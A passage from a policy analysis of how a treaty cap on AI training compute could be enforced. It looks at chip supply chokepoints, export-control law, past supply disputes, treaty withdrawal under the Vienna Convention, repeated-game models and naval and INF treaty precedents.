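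### China's own supply chain

China controls none of the chokepoints in the table, but export controls have pushed it to develop its own version of nearly every step. Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun making a recent type of HBM on a small scale.

China's main difficulty is quality. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that 26 percent of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked in September 2026, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. China also lacks a domestic replacement for ASML. In 2023 a Chinese company announced a lithography machine for much older, 28-nanometre chips, but nobody has put it into use.

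Huawei's output is small by world standards. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

But even a small share of Nvidia's output would be enough to break a low cap. If Nvidia sold 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, 1 percent would be 100,000. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian-language ServerNews report on the Institute for Progress study of Chinese compute, gives a forecast that China will have access to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, about 65 percent of them on American-designed chips. The other 35 percent would be about 3 million H100-equivalents. Some of those chips may contain foreign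 memory, and Chinese factories use foreign machines, so a complete cut-off would slow production, but it would not remove the chips already made.

Refusing China chips would therefore not keep it under 10^24 FLOP, but would make it much harder for China to keep up with the United States. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models already trail American ones by about six and a half months, and argues that they could not have come so close without American chips and other American help.

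### The chips already installed

New production matters only for a breach that needs new chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) already owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at about the end of 2025. That is about 14 million of the world total of 20.2 million used by Koopmanschap and Barten, which appears to count H100-equivalents at about that date. Google alone owned about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

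These totals are out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 estimate that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If it grew at that rate throughout 2026, the world would have around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. In the third quarter, the American company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips, a tenth of the earlier world total.

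A government can most easily seize chips on its own territory, whoever owns them. Customs and production data collected by Epoch AI suggest that 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and every other country share the remaining 18 percent. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the share of frontier computing power under American and Chinese control higher, at about 90 percent. American ownership of data centres abroad may explain part of the difference. Customers can also rent many large systems remotely, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so the users of a chip may be in a different country from the chip.

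Estimates for China vary widely because they count different things:

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten, from Epoch AI's ownership data | 1.12 million | Chips traced to Chinese owners |
| Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million | Chips smuggled in up to the end of 2025 |
| ChinaTalk | About 2.8 million | China's total compute, with wide uncertainty |
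| Institute for Progress, reported by ServerNews | 4.6 million | Compute available in 2026, including about 1 million rented abroad |

Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total, so large numbers of chips have evaded export controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher estimate than Epoch AI, but both measure chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, so the gap is not due to a difference in units. Comparisons with the United States are just as imprecise. The customs data imply an American lead of about seven to one, while 80,000 Hours gives sixteen to one. ServerNews describes the larger figure as a lead in computing power for training, which may explain the difference.

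Any of these counts is large compared with what a breach requires. The table applies the efficiency assumed by Scher and colleagues, half of peak speed, to larger clusters and longer runs:

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | 3.2 years |
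| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1 million | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

Scher and colleagues call the assumed efficiency realistic but optimistic. At half that efficiency, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 5.6 hours to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and about 234 days to reach 10^27. Very large clusters are also harder to run as one machine than the table implies. These limits do little to make a supply cut-off more effective, because one company can already use far more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI used about 1.7 million in 2025, almost all of them rented, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

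The stock would also wear out too slowly. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and the state could not replace them, 100,000 would shrink to about 59,000 in five years. These could still complete 10^24 FLOP in under five hours. Meanwhile, better algorithms would let the same chips train more capable models, unless the treaty's limits on research held.

Cutting off a state's chip supply stops its stock of AI compute from growing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the compute in use at the end of that year had been added during the year. Suppose a state with 1 percent of the world's compute lost all new supplies while everyone else's combined stock grew 2.6 times a year. Its share would fall to about 0.4 percent after one year and 0.15 percent after two.

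By contrast, the same calculation shows the United States, which starts with 72 percent of the world's compute, still holding about half after one year and 28 percent after two. Its share would probably fall more slowly than that, because the loss of American machines, designs and orders would slow chip production everywhere else. A treaty that limited the growth of other countries' compute would also slow the decline.

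Governments could make a cut-off more powerful by first reducing the stock of installed chips. Scher and colleagues consider a stricter treaty that would decommission existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to breach the treaty, which would give others time to intervene. Their draft instead leaves the chips in place under monitoring so that people can keep using existing AI systems. A government that expelled the inspectors could therefore use the chips immediately.

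### Which supplier states the argument fits

For a single run just above 10^24 FLOP, the argument applies to all four supplier states and to many buyer states. If Brazil already had 1,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete such a run even if it lost every future shipment. Controlling a chokepoint therefore gives a state no special immunity for runs of this size.

The differences appear when a state wants to train ever larger models for years. The Netherlands would have to rely on the AI chips it already had, since it makes none. South Korea and Taiwan could keep making chips for some months, or perhaps a year or two with good stockpiles, although Taiwan would need memory and South Korea would struggle to make advanced logic in large quantities. Each would then fall behind quickly. In the inequality p(S + R) ≥ G, the supply loss S is substantial for all three states, although part of it arrives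 late.

Only the United States could carry on alone at the largest scale for several years, mainly because it already has so many chips. Its new plants may lengthen that period, but they do not yet make it self-sufficient. In the long run it too would need EUV machines, Japanese materials and a good deal of foreign memory. To exploit that need, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea would have to withhold these supplies together for years from a country that supplies their own chip industries with software and machines.

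## Whether other suppliers would cut off one of their own

Suppliers can use another state's dependence against it only if their governments have the legal power to refuse exports and are willing to accept the consequences. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea mostly have that power, but it is much more doubtful that they would be willing to use it against the United States.

### What allied export laws allow

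Export controls outside the United States grew largely out of agreements against the spread of weapons. One of these, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lists civilian goods that need an export licence because they have military uses. It would help little against a state that broke a compute cap, because members add items by consensus, usually only once a year, and Russia is a member. The founding document also rules out measures "directed against any state or group of states".

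Governments would therefore have to act under their own laws. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the allied suppliers can all require licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines. The European Union cannot order such controls, but its rules let a member state impose them alone for reasons of public security. The Netherlands did so for chipmaking machines in June 2023. Japan used a 1949 trade law to control 23 types of machine that year. South Korea and Taiwan can also restrict sales to particular buyers, and both have separate rules to stop their companies from helping the Chinese chip industry.

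A government that requires an export licence can refuse it for a friendly destination as well as a hostile one. But the allies' controls cover goods better than services. According to CSIS, the allies restrict services only when they relate to weapons of mass destruction, a category in which they do not include advanced chipmaking. The Dutch government could refuse a licence for a new EUV machine bound for Arizona, but it might need a new law to make ASML withdraw its engineers from a plant there.

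New controls also take time to take effect. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their restrictions in March 2023, but Japan's began in July and the Netherlands' in September. Chinese companies stockpiled in the meantime. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. A treaty could shorten the delay by requiring each party to pass the necessary laws when it joins.

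### How the United States could strike back

Under its foreign direct product rule (FDPR), the United States claims control over goods that foreign companies make abroad if they use American technology or software, or equipment derived from either. None of its allies can match this power. In December 2024 it extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chips. It counts chips made with American machines as American, a definition that CSIS concludes covers practically every chip in the world. The extension also restricted memory and machines sold from South Korea, with a possible exemption if its government adopted equivalent controls.

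The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would turn the rule into an ultimatum to the Netherlands and Japan. They would have 150 days to match American restrictions on China, according to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026). If they failed, the United States would extend the rule to any machine with a single American component or piece of software, which includes nearly everything ASML builds.

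The FDPR is of limited use against a supplier because it lets the United States forbid sales but not compel them. If the Dutch government refused to export EUV machines to Arizona, the United States could not use the rule to obtain them. American officials could respond by forbidding ASML to sell to Taiwan and South Korea. That would hurt ASML badly, since less than 1 percent of its revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe in 2025. But it would also slow the factories that make America's chips.

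American officials would have other ways to retaliate. They could block exports of the American light source for EUV machines or cut off access to American AI models. Casteels recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its most advanced models, and Europeans lost them for nearly three weeks.

Taiwan would lose more in sales than the Netherlands, because American companies design nearly all the AI chips that TSMC makes. It would worry more about its defence, for which it relies on the United States, as Modern Diplomacy's *The Tech Cold War* (2026) notes. South Korea relies on American troops and nuclear weapons to deter North Korea. An American president could put pressure on either government just by casting doubt on this protection, since the doubt could encourage China or North Korea. A Taiwanese government would refuse chips to the United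 States only if it feared an American breach of the caps more than losing American help against China.

### The talks over ASML

For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials about negotiations between 2022 and 2024. The aim was to test whether ASML gives the Netherlands bargaining power. American officials wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from selling China its better deep ultraviolet machines, which are a generation older than EUV machines.

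The Dutch appear to have benefited from acting later than the United States, which restricted its own equipment makers in October 2022. A US official called those restrictions a "down payment" towards an agreement. The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, but the Dutch did not impose controls until June, and then issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent China 21 lithography machines in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14 to 29 percent in a year.

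The interviews suggest a different explanation for the delay. The two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences soon after the Americans discovered how many machines ASML was shipping. One American official described the FDPR as a "pistol on the table", but his colleagues had held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. Some of them later wished they had pushed harder. None cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

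Former officials may exaggerate how little they had to fear, and the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from the United States. The talks were about sales to China, and a Dutch government that thought an American training run might endanger its own population would have a much stronger reason to resist. Even so, American officials had a real dispute with the state that controls the industry's strongest chokepoint, and the possibility of a cut-off did not affect their decisions.

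Dylan concludes that a middle power, a state with some influence but far less than the United States or China, has real leverage over a stronger state only under three conditions. The stronger state must be unable to replace the product easily, and it must lose more from a cut-off than the middle power does. The middle power must also be able to withstand escalation, at least for a time. The Netherlands meets the first condition, but probably not the other two. Taiwan could do the United States greater and faster damage than the Netherlands could, but it is also less able to withstand escalation.

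### Three supply disputes

Governments have restricted supplies to important trading partners before. In July 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals used in chipmaking. It also removed South Korea from its list of trusted trade partners. Japan cited security concerns, but the decision followed South Korean court rulings that Japanese companies must compensate Koreans who had done forced labour for them during colonial rule. The case shows that one supplier may act against another even when both are American allies.

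It also shows how companies can get around such a measure. A 2023 World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese companies moved production of the chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the FDPR. Japan lifted the special licence requirements in March 2023, after a new South Korean government proposed to pay the compensation through a Korean foundation. It restored South Korea's trusted status that July. ASML might similarly respond to a Dutch ban by moving production to the US, where it already has large operations in Connecticut and California, but Zeiss would still have to send mirrors from Germany.

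China had much more success against the United States. In April 2025, after President Trump announced steep tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, and for the magnets themselves. Within weeks, some car plants had to pause production. Teer (2025), in a brief for the EU's Institute for Security Studies, describes how China used these and earlier controls to restrict supplies of critical minerals to the United States and most other countries. Trump soon lowered tariffs and again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China. He later allowed sales of the more powerful H200.

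China announced even wider controls in October, then suspended them after Trump and Xi met late that month. Großwald's *Semiconductor Sanctions and Military Technology* describes the resulting truce as a pause rather than a settlement. A year later, the US government was still urging China to export more rare earths and accusing it of breaking the truce, according to Business Today.

The American concessions are the best evidence that a supply cut-off can change American policy, even on AI chips, but their timing does not prove that the mineral controls caused them. China had also raised its tariffs, and investors had become alarmed. China met all three of Dylan's conditions because it dominated rare-earth refining, had great economic strength and did not depend on American protection. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have chokepoints of similar importance but are far less able to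 withstand the American response.

A dispute over Nexperia in the autumn of 2025 showed how exposed the Dutch were to Chinese retaliation. Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and other products, belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over Nexperia's decisions, because it feared that Wingtech would move Nexperia's technology and production out of Europe. Within days, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged most of the company's chips. Carmakers ran short of parts, and Honda had to cut production in North America.

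China began to grant exemptions in early November, after Trump and Xi met, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, after holding out for seven weeks. The Dutch and Chinese parts of the company kept quarrelling. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj takes the case as proof that owning useful companies can expose a country to more pressure. The United States and China also did much to settle the trade side of the dispute between themselves, which suggests that a middle power may have little control over a confrontation once it has begun.

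### The European debate about ASML

The idea of using ASML against the United States drew the most attention in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on European countries, including the Netherlands, that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. The financial group Macquarie listed possible European responses, including a tax on exports that Americans would struggle to replace, such as chipmaking equipment (Fortune, 2026). Trump dropped the tariff threat before any European government tried this.

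Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that ASML's machines give Europe "great leverage" over the chip industry. In *Europe's Trump Cards*, Sigl-Glöckner, Inan and colleagues (2026) define leverage as the ability to harm others without suffering proportionate harm, so a smaller power can have it over a larger one. They think Europe has more leverage than people assume, partly because it controls chokepoints in uranium enrichment and turbines and has a consumer market worth $10 trillion. If they are right, the Netherlands could rely on other European threats to discourage American retaliation over ASML.

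To cut off another supplier, the Dutch would need the support of the rest of Europe. Schenk (2026) points out that each decision to restrict ASML's exports "falls on The Hague alone, and so does the retaliation". He wants the EU to take over export control so that all its members share the consequences. Bruegel, the Brussels think tank that published the analysis behind his article, advises the EU to make itself indispensable by building on its strengths in chips instead of trying to produce everything.

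Past experience gives the Dutch little reason to expect such support. According to IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, the US government even brought its support for Ukraine into the earlier talks, and the Dutch could expect little help from the EU. Casteels adds that the United States prefers to deal with European capitals one at a time. Blackman, in *ASML's warning for Europe*, doubts that pooling would be enough, because no region controls enough of the supply chain to direct events just by deciding who gets chips.

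The EU has one collective tool, the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023. CSIS's *How Could Europe Respond to Future U.S. Threats to Greenland?* explains that it can include export restrictions, needs a qualified majority of member states and has never been used. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the EU considered using it in response to American tariffs but decided against it. Its purpose is to counter foreign pressure on the EU's own policies, and an American training run above the cap would not be such pressure. The EU might be able to use it later, if the United States punished the Netherlands for withholding machines.

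Dutch cooperation with American controls is also conditional. Bond University published a commentary in early 2026 arguing that the Dutch accepted lost sales on the assumption that the United States was a reliable partner, and that recent American conduct was testing that assumption. If the United States became less reliable, the Dutch would have less to lose by refusing it. But it might also retaliate more harshly, and the concern for alliances that restrained the Biden administration in 2023 might no longer protect the Dutch.

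### Proposals to use chokepoints for an AI agreement

Few proposals for AI agreements consider a supply cut-off against the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that states with export controls could form a Secure Chips Agreement and refuse advanced chips to "compute havens", countries that let developers avoid regulation. That would be a strong threat against a small country with an ambitious data-centre industry, but the agreement is not designed for use against one of the states that run the controls. The paper also envisages an American-led partnership to build advanced AI.

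Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that middle powers bargain directly with the United States. It argues that the United States needs countries such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to beat China, and that they should use that need to avoid being left behind. Their influence would come from helping the United States compete, so it would be greatest while the race continued. They could perhaps use the same bargain to demand restraint, but to enforce a cap they would have to be willing to stop helping, which could give China the advantage if it was also breaking the cap.

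Under a more ambitious plan, middle powers would sign a binding agreement against superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China, and would bear any retaliation together. But the United States could approach members separately and reward whoever left first. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the group together, but only if members feared one another more than they feared the United States. The plan's supporters accept that it could work only if middle-power governments came to take the dangers of superintelligence very seriously.

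Such a change in beliefs would alter most of the calculations in this debate. In every dispute described so far, governments were weighing trade, technology or ordinary security interests, and none thought that giving way might lead to human extinction. A government that did might accept losses that the Dutch refused to risk over sales to China. But it would also have to believe that its cut-off could stop the dangerous project, and the United States already has enough chips to continue for years.

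### The San Francisco Declaration

Most of the suppliers have been moving closer to the United States since late 2025. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure AI supply chains. According to VOA, the founding signatories included Japan and South Korea, and the State Department presented the group as a way to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that might exploit it.

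The Netherlands joined Pax Silica on 23 June 2026. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, describes the timing as awkward because Dutch officials were in Washington that week to lobby against the MATCH Act. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) says joining did not settle the dispute but gave the two governments a place to negotiate. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts Taiwan among the group's participants alongside 24 countries and the EU, and notes that critics have called the group unfocused and non-binding.

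On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Two of the four supplier states, the Netherlands and Taiwan, did not sign that day. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

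The declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits its signatories to very little. They affirm that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on subjects such as supply-chain cooperation and security. The declaration does not limit training, require signatories to sell or withhold chips, or provide a procedure for dealing with a signatory that misbehaves.

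Its purpose is to protect the participants' technology from "hostile actors", so it is a poor basis for cutting off the United States. The signatories also support coordinated action against "economic coercion" and supply disruptions. American officials could cite that language if South Korea or Japan withheld memory or materials to enforce a cap.

Signing also did not protect a country from American controls. The day after the declaration, the United States announced its new licensing rule for chips going to Singapore and four other countries. The working groups might still help enforcement against other states by getting officials used to comparing information and coordinating refusals. That would help much less if the country that convened the group broke the cap than if, for example, the Netherlands did.

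### Cutting off the United States or a smaller supplier

The likelihood of a cut-off depends greatly on which supplier breaks the cap:

| State that breaks the cap | Who would have to refuse supplies | Main cost to them | Likely American role |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea | Lost American sales, the FDPR, weaker military protection | Retaliates |
| Netherlands | United States, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea | Fewer new EUV machines | Could lead |
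| Taiwan | United States, Netherlands and Japan | Loss of most advanced logic chips | Could lead, at great cost to itself |
| South Korea | United States, Netherlands and Japan | Loss of most high-bandwidth memory | Could lead, at considerable cost |

The effect of doubt can be added to the earlier inequality. Let q be the chance that the other suppliers carry out the cut-off once they detect a breach. The expected loss must then satisfy:

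p(qS + R) ≥ G

In the earlier example, G was 10, p was 0.8 and R was 4, so qS must be at least 8.5. The buyer state's supply loss S was 15, so a q of 57 percent is enough. The partly dependent supplier would lose less from a cut-off, with an S of 9, so q must be 94 percent, meaning the supplier must be almost certain that the cut-off will happen.

Suppose the partly dependent supplier is the United States and a full cut-off requires all four of the others. If each were 80 percent likely to take part and decided independently, the chance that all four would do so would be 41 percent. To raise that chance to 94 percent, each would have to be nearly 99 percent likely to take part. Real governments would watch one another, so their decisions would not be independent. This might help if they had agreed to act on the same day. Otherwise each would have a reason to wait, because the first to cut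 off supplies would face American retaliation alone.

A partial cut-off would still do some damage. Taiwan could do the most, hurting the United States within months by withholding finished chips, but it is also the least likely supplier to refuse. A Dutch refusal to sell new chipmaking machines would take years to have its full effect, giving the United States plenty of time to pressure the Dutch.

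For a breach by the Netherlands or South Korea, q could be much higher. The United States could start the cut-off and use the FDPR to stop companies elsewhere from supplying what was withheld. The Dutch and Japanese decisions to follow American controls on China in 2023 suggest that other suppliers would probably join. Taiwan is the hardest of the three to punish. A cut-off there would deprive American companies of most of their advanced chips and weaken a partner that the United States wants to keep out of Chinese control, so American officials might prefer to threaten to withdraw military support. If any of the three broke the cap as part of a project that the United States approved of, it would probably face no cut-off.

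## Answering a breach by leaving the cap

Other suppliers would probably not cut off the United States, but China could answer an American breach by training large models of its own. This response, in which a state stops observing the cap because another state has breached it, is called reciprocal withdrawal. A state can do this without controlling a chokepoint, provided it has enough chips and skilled developers to make the violator worry about the competition. The violator's resulting loss counts towards R in the deterrence inequality, so reciprocal withdrawal could deter even a state whose supply loss S is zero.

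Withholding chips gradually weakens the violator and keeps the cap in force for everyone else, while leaving the cap in response to a breach does neither. If China responded to an American breach by also exceeding the cap, two countries would be training models above it instead of one, and the United States would keep all its chips. If the reason for the cap is that such models are dangerous, this penalty would probably add to the danger.

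### What treaty law allows

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out when a breach releases the other parties from their obligations. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law. Article 60, in the text published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1980), applies only to a "material breach", which is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. A training run far above the cap would surely qualify, but filing a chip register a week late probably would not.

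If only the United States and China had signed the treaty, a material breach by one would entitle the other to suspend or terminate it. With more parties, the options depend on who responds:

| Who responds | What Article 60 allows |
|---|---|
| All the other parties, unanimously | Suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or for everyone |
| A party that the breach specially affects | Suspend the treaty between itself and the violator |
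| Any other party acting alone | Suspend its own obligations, if the breach radically changes every party's position |

The last rule fits a compute cap. A state cannot observe the cap towards Brazil while breaking it towards the United States, because a model trained above the limit affects everyone. After a serious American breach, any other party could probably use this rule to suspend its own obligations. It would not need American consent, whereas the United States could block a decision of the MIRI draft's Executive Council.

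The procedure is slow, however. A state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties and then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after a year, either side can start conciliation, which ends in a non-binding report. A large cluster could finish a forbidden run within days, so a state responding to the breach would have to claim special urgency.

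A state that suspends a treaty must also avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption. Training a large model might be such an act, because the model would still exist after the treaty resumed.

Many arms control treaties also let a party leave without proving a breach. The usual clause lets a state withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has such a clause and requires 90 days' notice. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice.

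### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

States have no common government, so anything that makes them cooperate must be consistent with what Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, calls "sovereignty and self-help". Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, observes that states cannot guarantee their promises, yet often bind themselves to arrangements that benefit them all. Reciprocity is one explanation for how they do this.

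In the summary of his 1986 article in International Organization, Keohane distinguishes specific from diffuse reciprocity. In specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of equivalent value. In diffuse reciprocity, a state may deal with a whole group, equivalence is less strict, and norms of obligation matter more.

A cap between the United States and China would rest mainly on specific reciprocity. Each would give up large training runs because the other did, and each could respond to a breach with its own. The Netherlands could not offer the United States the same exchange, because it has no comparable AI industry to restrain. It would have to rely on diffuse reciprocity, hoping that American leaders cared about their obligations to the treaty's members as a group. Keohane thinks neither form is a perfect way to secure cooperation, though some institutions, particularly in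 trade, get some of the benefits of both.

### A repeated game

A simple game shows when the threat to leave would be enough to deter a breach. Suppose two states choose in each round whether to keep the cap. If both keep it, each gets 3. If one breaks it alone, it gets 5 in that round and the other gets 0. The other state then leaves the cap for good, and each gets 1 a round in the uncapped race. These numbers, like those in the variations below, are illustrative, not estimates for real states.

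The result depends on how much a state cares about later rounds. Let w be the weight it puts on the next round compared with the present one. With a w of 0.8, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.8 if it comes one round later and 0.64 if it comes two rounds later. A payoff of 1 in every round, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − w) in total. Keeping the cap is at least as good as breaking it if:

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

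Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5. A government that gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one will keep the cap, but one that faces an election soon might not.

The threat depends on how much the other state's exit hurts. If the violator gets x a round afterwards instead of 1, the condition becomes w ≥ 2/(5 − x):

| Violator's payoff per round after the other state leaves (x) | Weight needed for compliance |
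|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 4.5 | 4, which is impossible |

The last row represents a partner with no AI industry. If it leaves the cap, it has few chips to train with, so its exit barely affects the violator. Since w cannot exceed 1, no amount of patience makes compliance worthwhile. The same is true whenever x is 3 or more, because the violator then does at least as well without the treaty as with it.

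Only China's departure would therefore worry the United States much. Chinese models trail American ones closely enough that x might be well below 3. But American export controls push x up, and the more they hold back Chinese AI, the less the United States would have to fear from China leaving the cap.

The difficulty is reversed when one of the smaller supplier states breaches the cap. An American exit would hurt the Netherlands, which could hardly compete in an uncapped race. But one Dutch training run would give the United States little reason to abandon a cap it valued, since it could organise a supply cut-off instead.

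Slow detection also weakens the threat. If the violator collects 5 for two rounds before the other state responds, the weight needed rises from 0.5 to 0.71.

### When the threat fails

In the basic game, the responder is willing to leave the cap after a breach because racing gives it 1 a round and staying capped alone gives it 0. But if a race is so dangerous that the responder gets −2 from it, the responder does better by staying capped and getting 0. A violator that understands this can break the cap and get 5 in every round. A government that believes a race could end in human extinction will therefore find it hard to make a credible threat to race.

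A temporary withdrawal might still be credible. If the responder expects one round of racing to persuade the violator to restore the cap, it expects to get −2 once and 3 in each later round. That is no worse than getting 0 in every round if w is at least 0.4. Temporary retaliation works with tariffs, which a government can lower again. It works less well with AI, because a model trained during the retaliation still exists after the cap is restored.

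The threat also works only if there is a later round in which to carry it out. If the first breach decides the contest, for example by producing a system that gives its owner a permanent lead, it no longer matters whether the others leave the cap. The violator keeps its 5 a round, and again no weight is enough.

Suppose instead that a breach has a chance d of being decisive and otherwise leads to the ordinary race. To be deterred by the threat of withdrawal, the violator must then place a weight of at least 0.5/(1 − d) on the future, which is 0.67 if the chance is one in four. Once the chance reaches one half, the threat fails to deter even the most patient violator. Reciprocal withdrawal is so better suited to deterring breaches that bring a modest commercial or military advantage than to deterring an attempt to build superintelligence.

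Real governments are also less unified than the players in such a game. In the same issue of International Organization, Joanne Gowa reviews the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games and objects that it understates the role of domestic politics. An American president, for instance, might break the cap to satisfy a domestic industry even if the country as a whole would lose.

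### The escalator clause of 1936

Governments have tried to make this kind of response more orderly. In the London Naval Treaty of 1936, Britain, France, the United States and several British dominions limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan had walked out of the conference, and neither Japan nor Italy had signed when the treaty went before the US Senate, according to testimony reproduced by ibiblio. The parties therefore had to decide what to do if an outsider built bigger ships.

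Their answer was Article 25, known as the escalator clause. Under the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, if a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, each party could depart from those limits as far as its security required. It had to tell the other parties exactly what it planned and why. The parties would then consult to keep any departures to a minimum, and none could act for three months.

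In 1937 Britain planned to ask Japan to avoid anything that would trigger the clause and so bring down "the whole Treaty system", according to a telegram in the US State Department archives. By early 1938 Britain had reports of oversized Japanese battleships. It asked Japan to deny them and, when Japan refused, treated them as substantially correct, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*.

American officials worried about acting on such evidence. According to a memorandum by the diplomat Pierrepont Moffat, Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the conference, thought the United States could not certify that Japan had authorised or built such ships. Davis preferred Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstance and did not require that finding. But Article 26 let a party change its building programme only for the current year, while Article 25 lifted the limits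 on ship size for the rest of the treaty's term.

The United States still chose Article 25. In a telegram of 8 March 1938, it said it did not want any new upper limit on battleships or their guns (US State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). It gave formal notice at the beginning of April. France said it would invoke the clause only if another European power exceeded 35,000 tons (Papers Past, *NAVAL FORCE*). The Evening Post's *JAPAN NOT REPLYING* (1938) reported that Japan did not intend to reply to the British and American notes.

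After three months of talks, Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol on 30 June that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. It kept the maximum gun calibre at 16 inches, as the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that day (Hansard, 1938). Italy joined in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

The clause failed to deter Japan, which had begun building the battleship Yamato in November 1937, with 18-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons. It did more to restrain the states that used it. The United States had wanted no upper limit but accepted one, and the treaty survived Japan's challenge, although war began in Europe only fourteen months later.

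A compute cap could have a similar clause. After a breach, the parties might raise the ceiling from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of abandoning it. This limited response would be less dangerous to carry out and so more credible, but it would also punish the violator less. The naval clause dealt only with states outside the treaty, while a compute cap's clause would also have to cover breaches by parties.

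### The end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a closer parallel, because one of its two parties accused the other of cheating. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violating the treaty.

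In December 2018 the American government declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, using both legal routes described above. It left in August and within three weeks tested a missile the treaty had forbidden. Russia kept its missile. Scher and colleagues note that in 2025 Russia announced it would no longer abide by the treaty.

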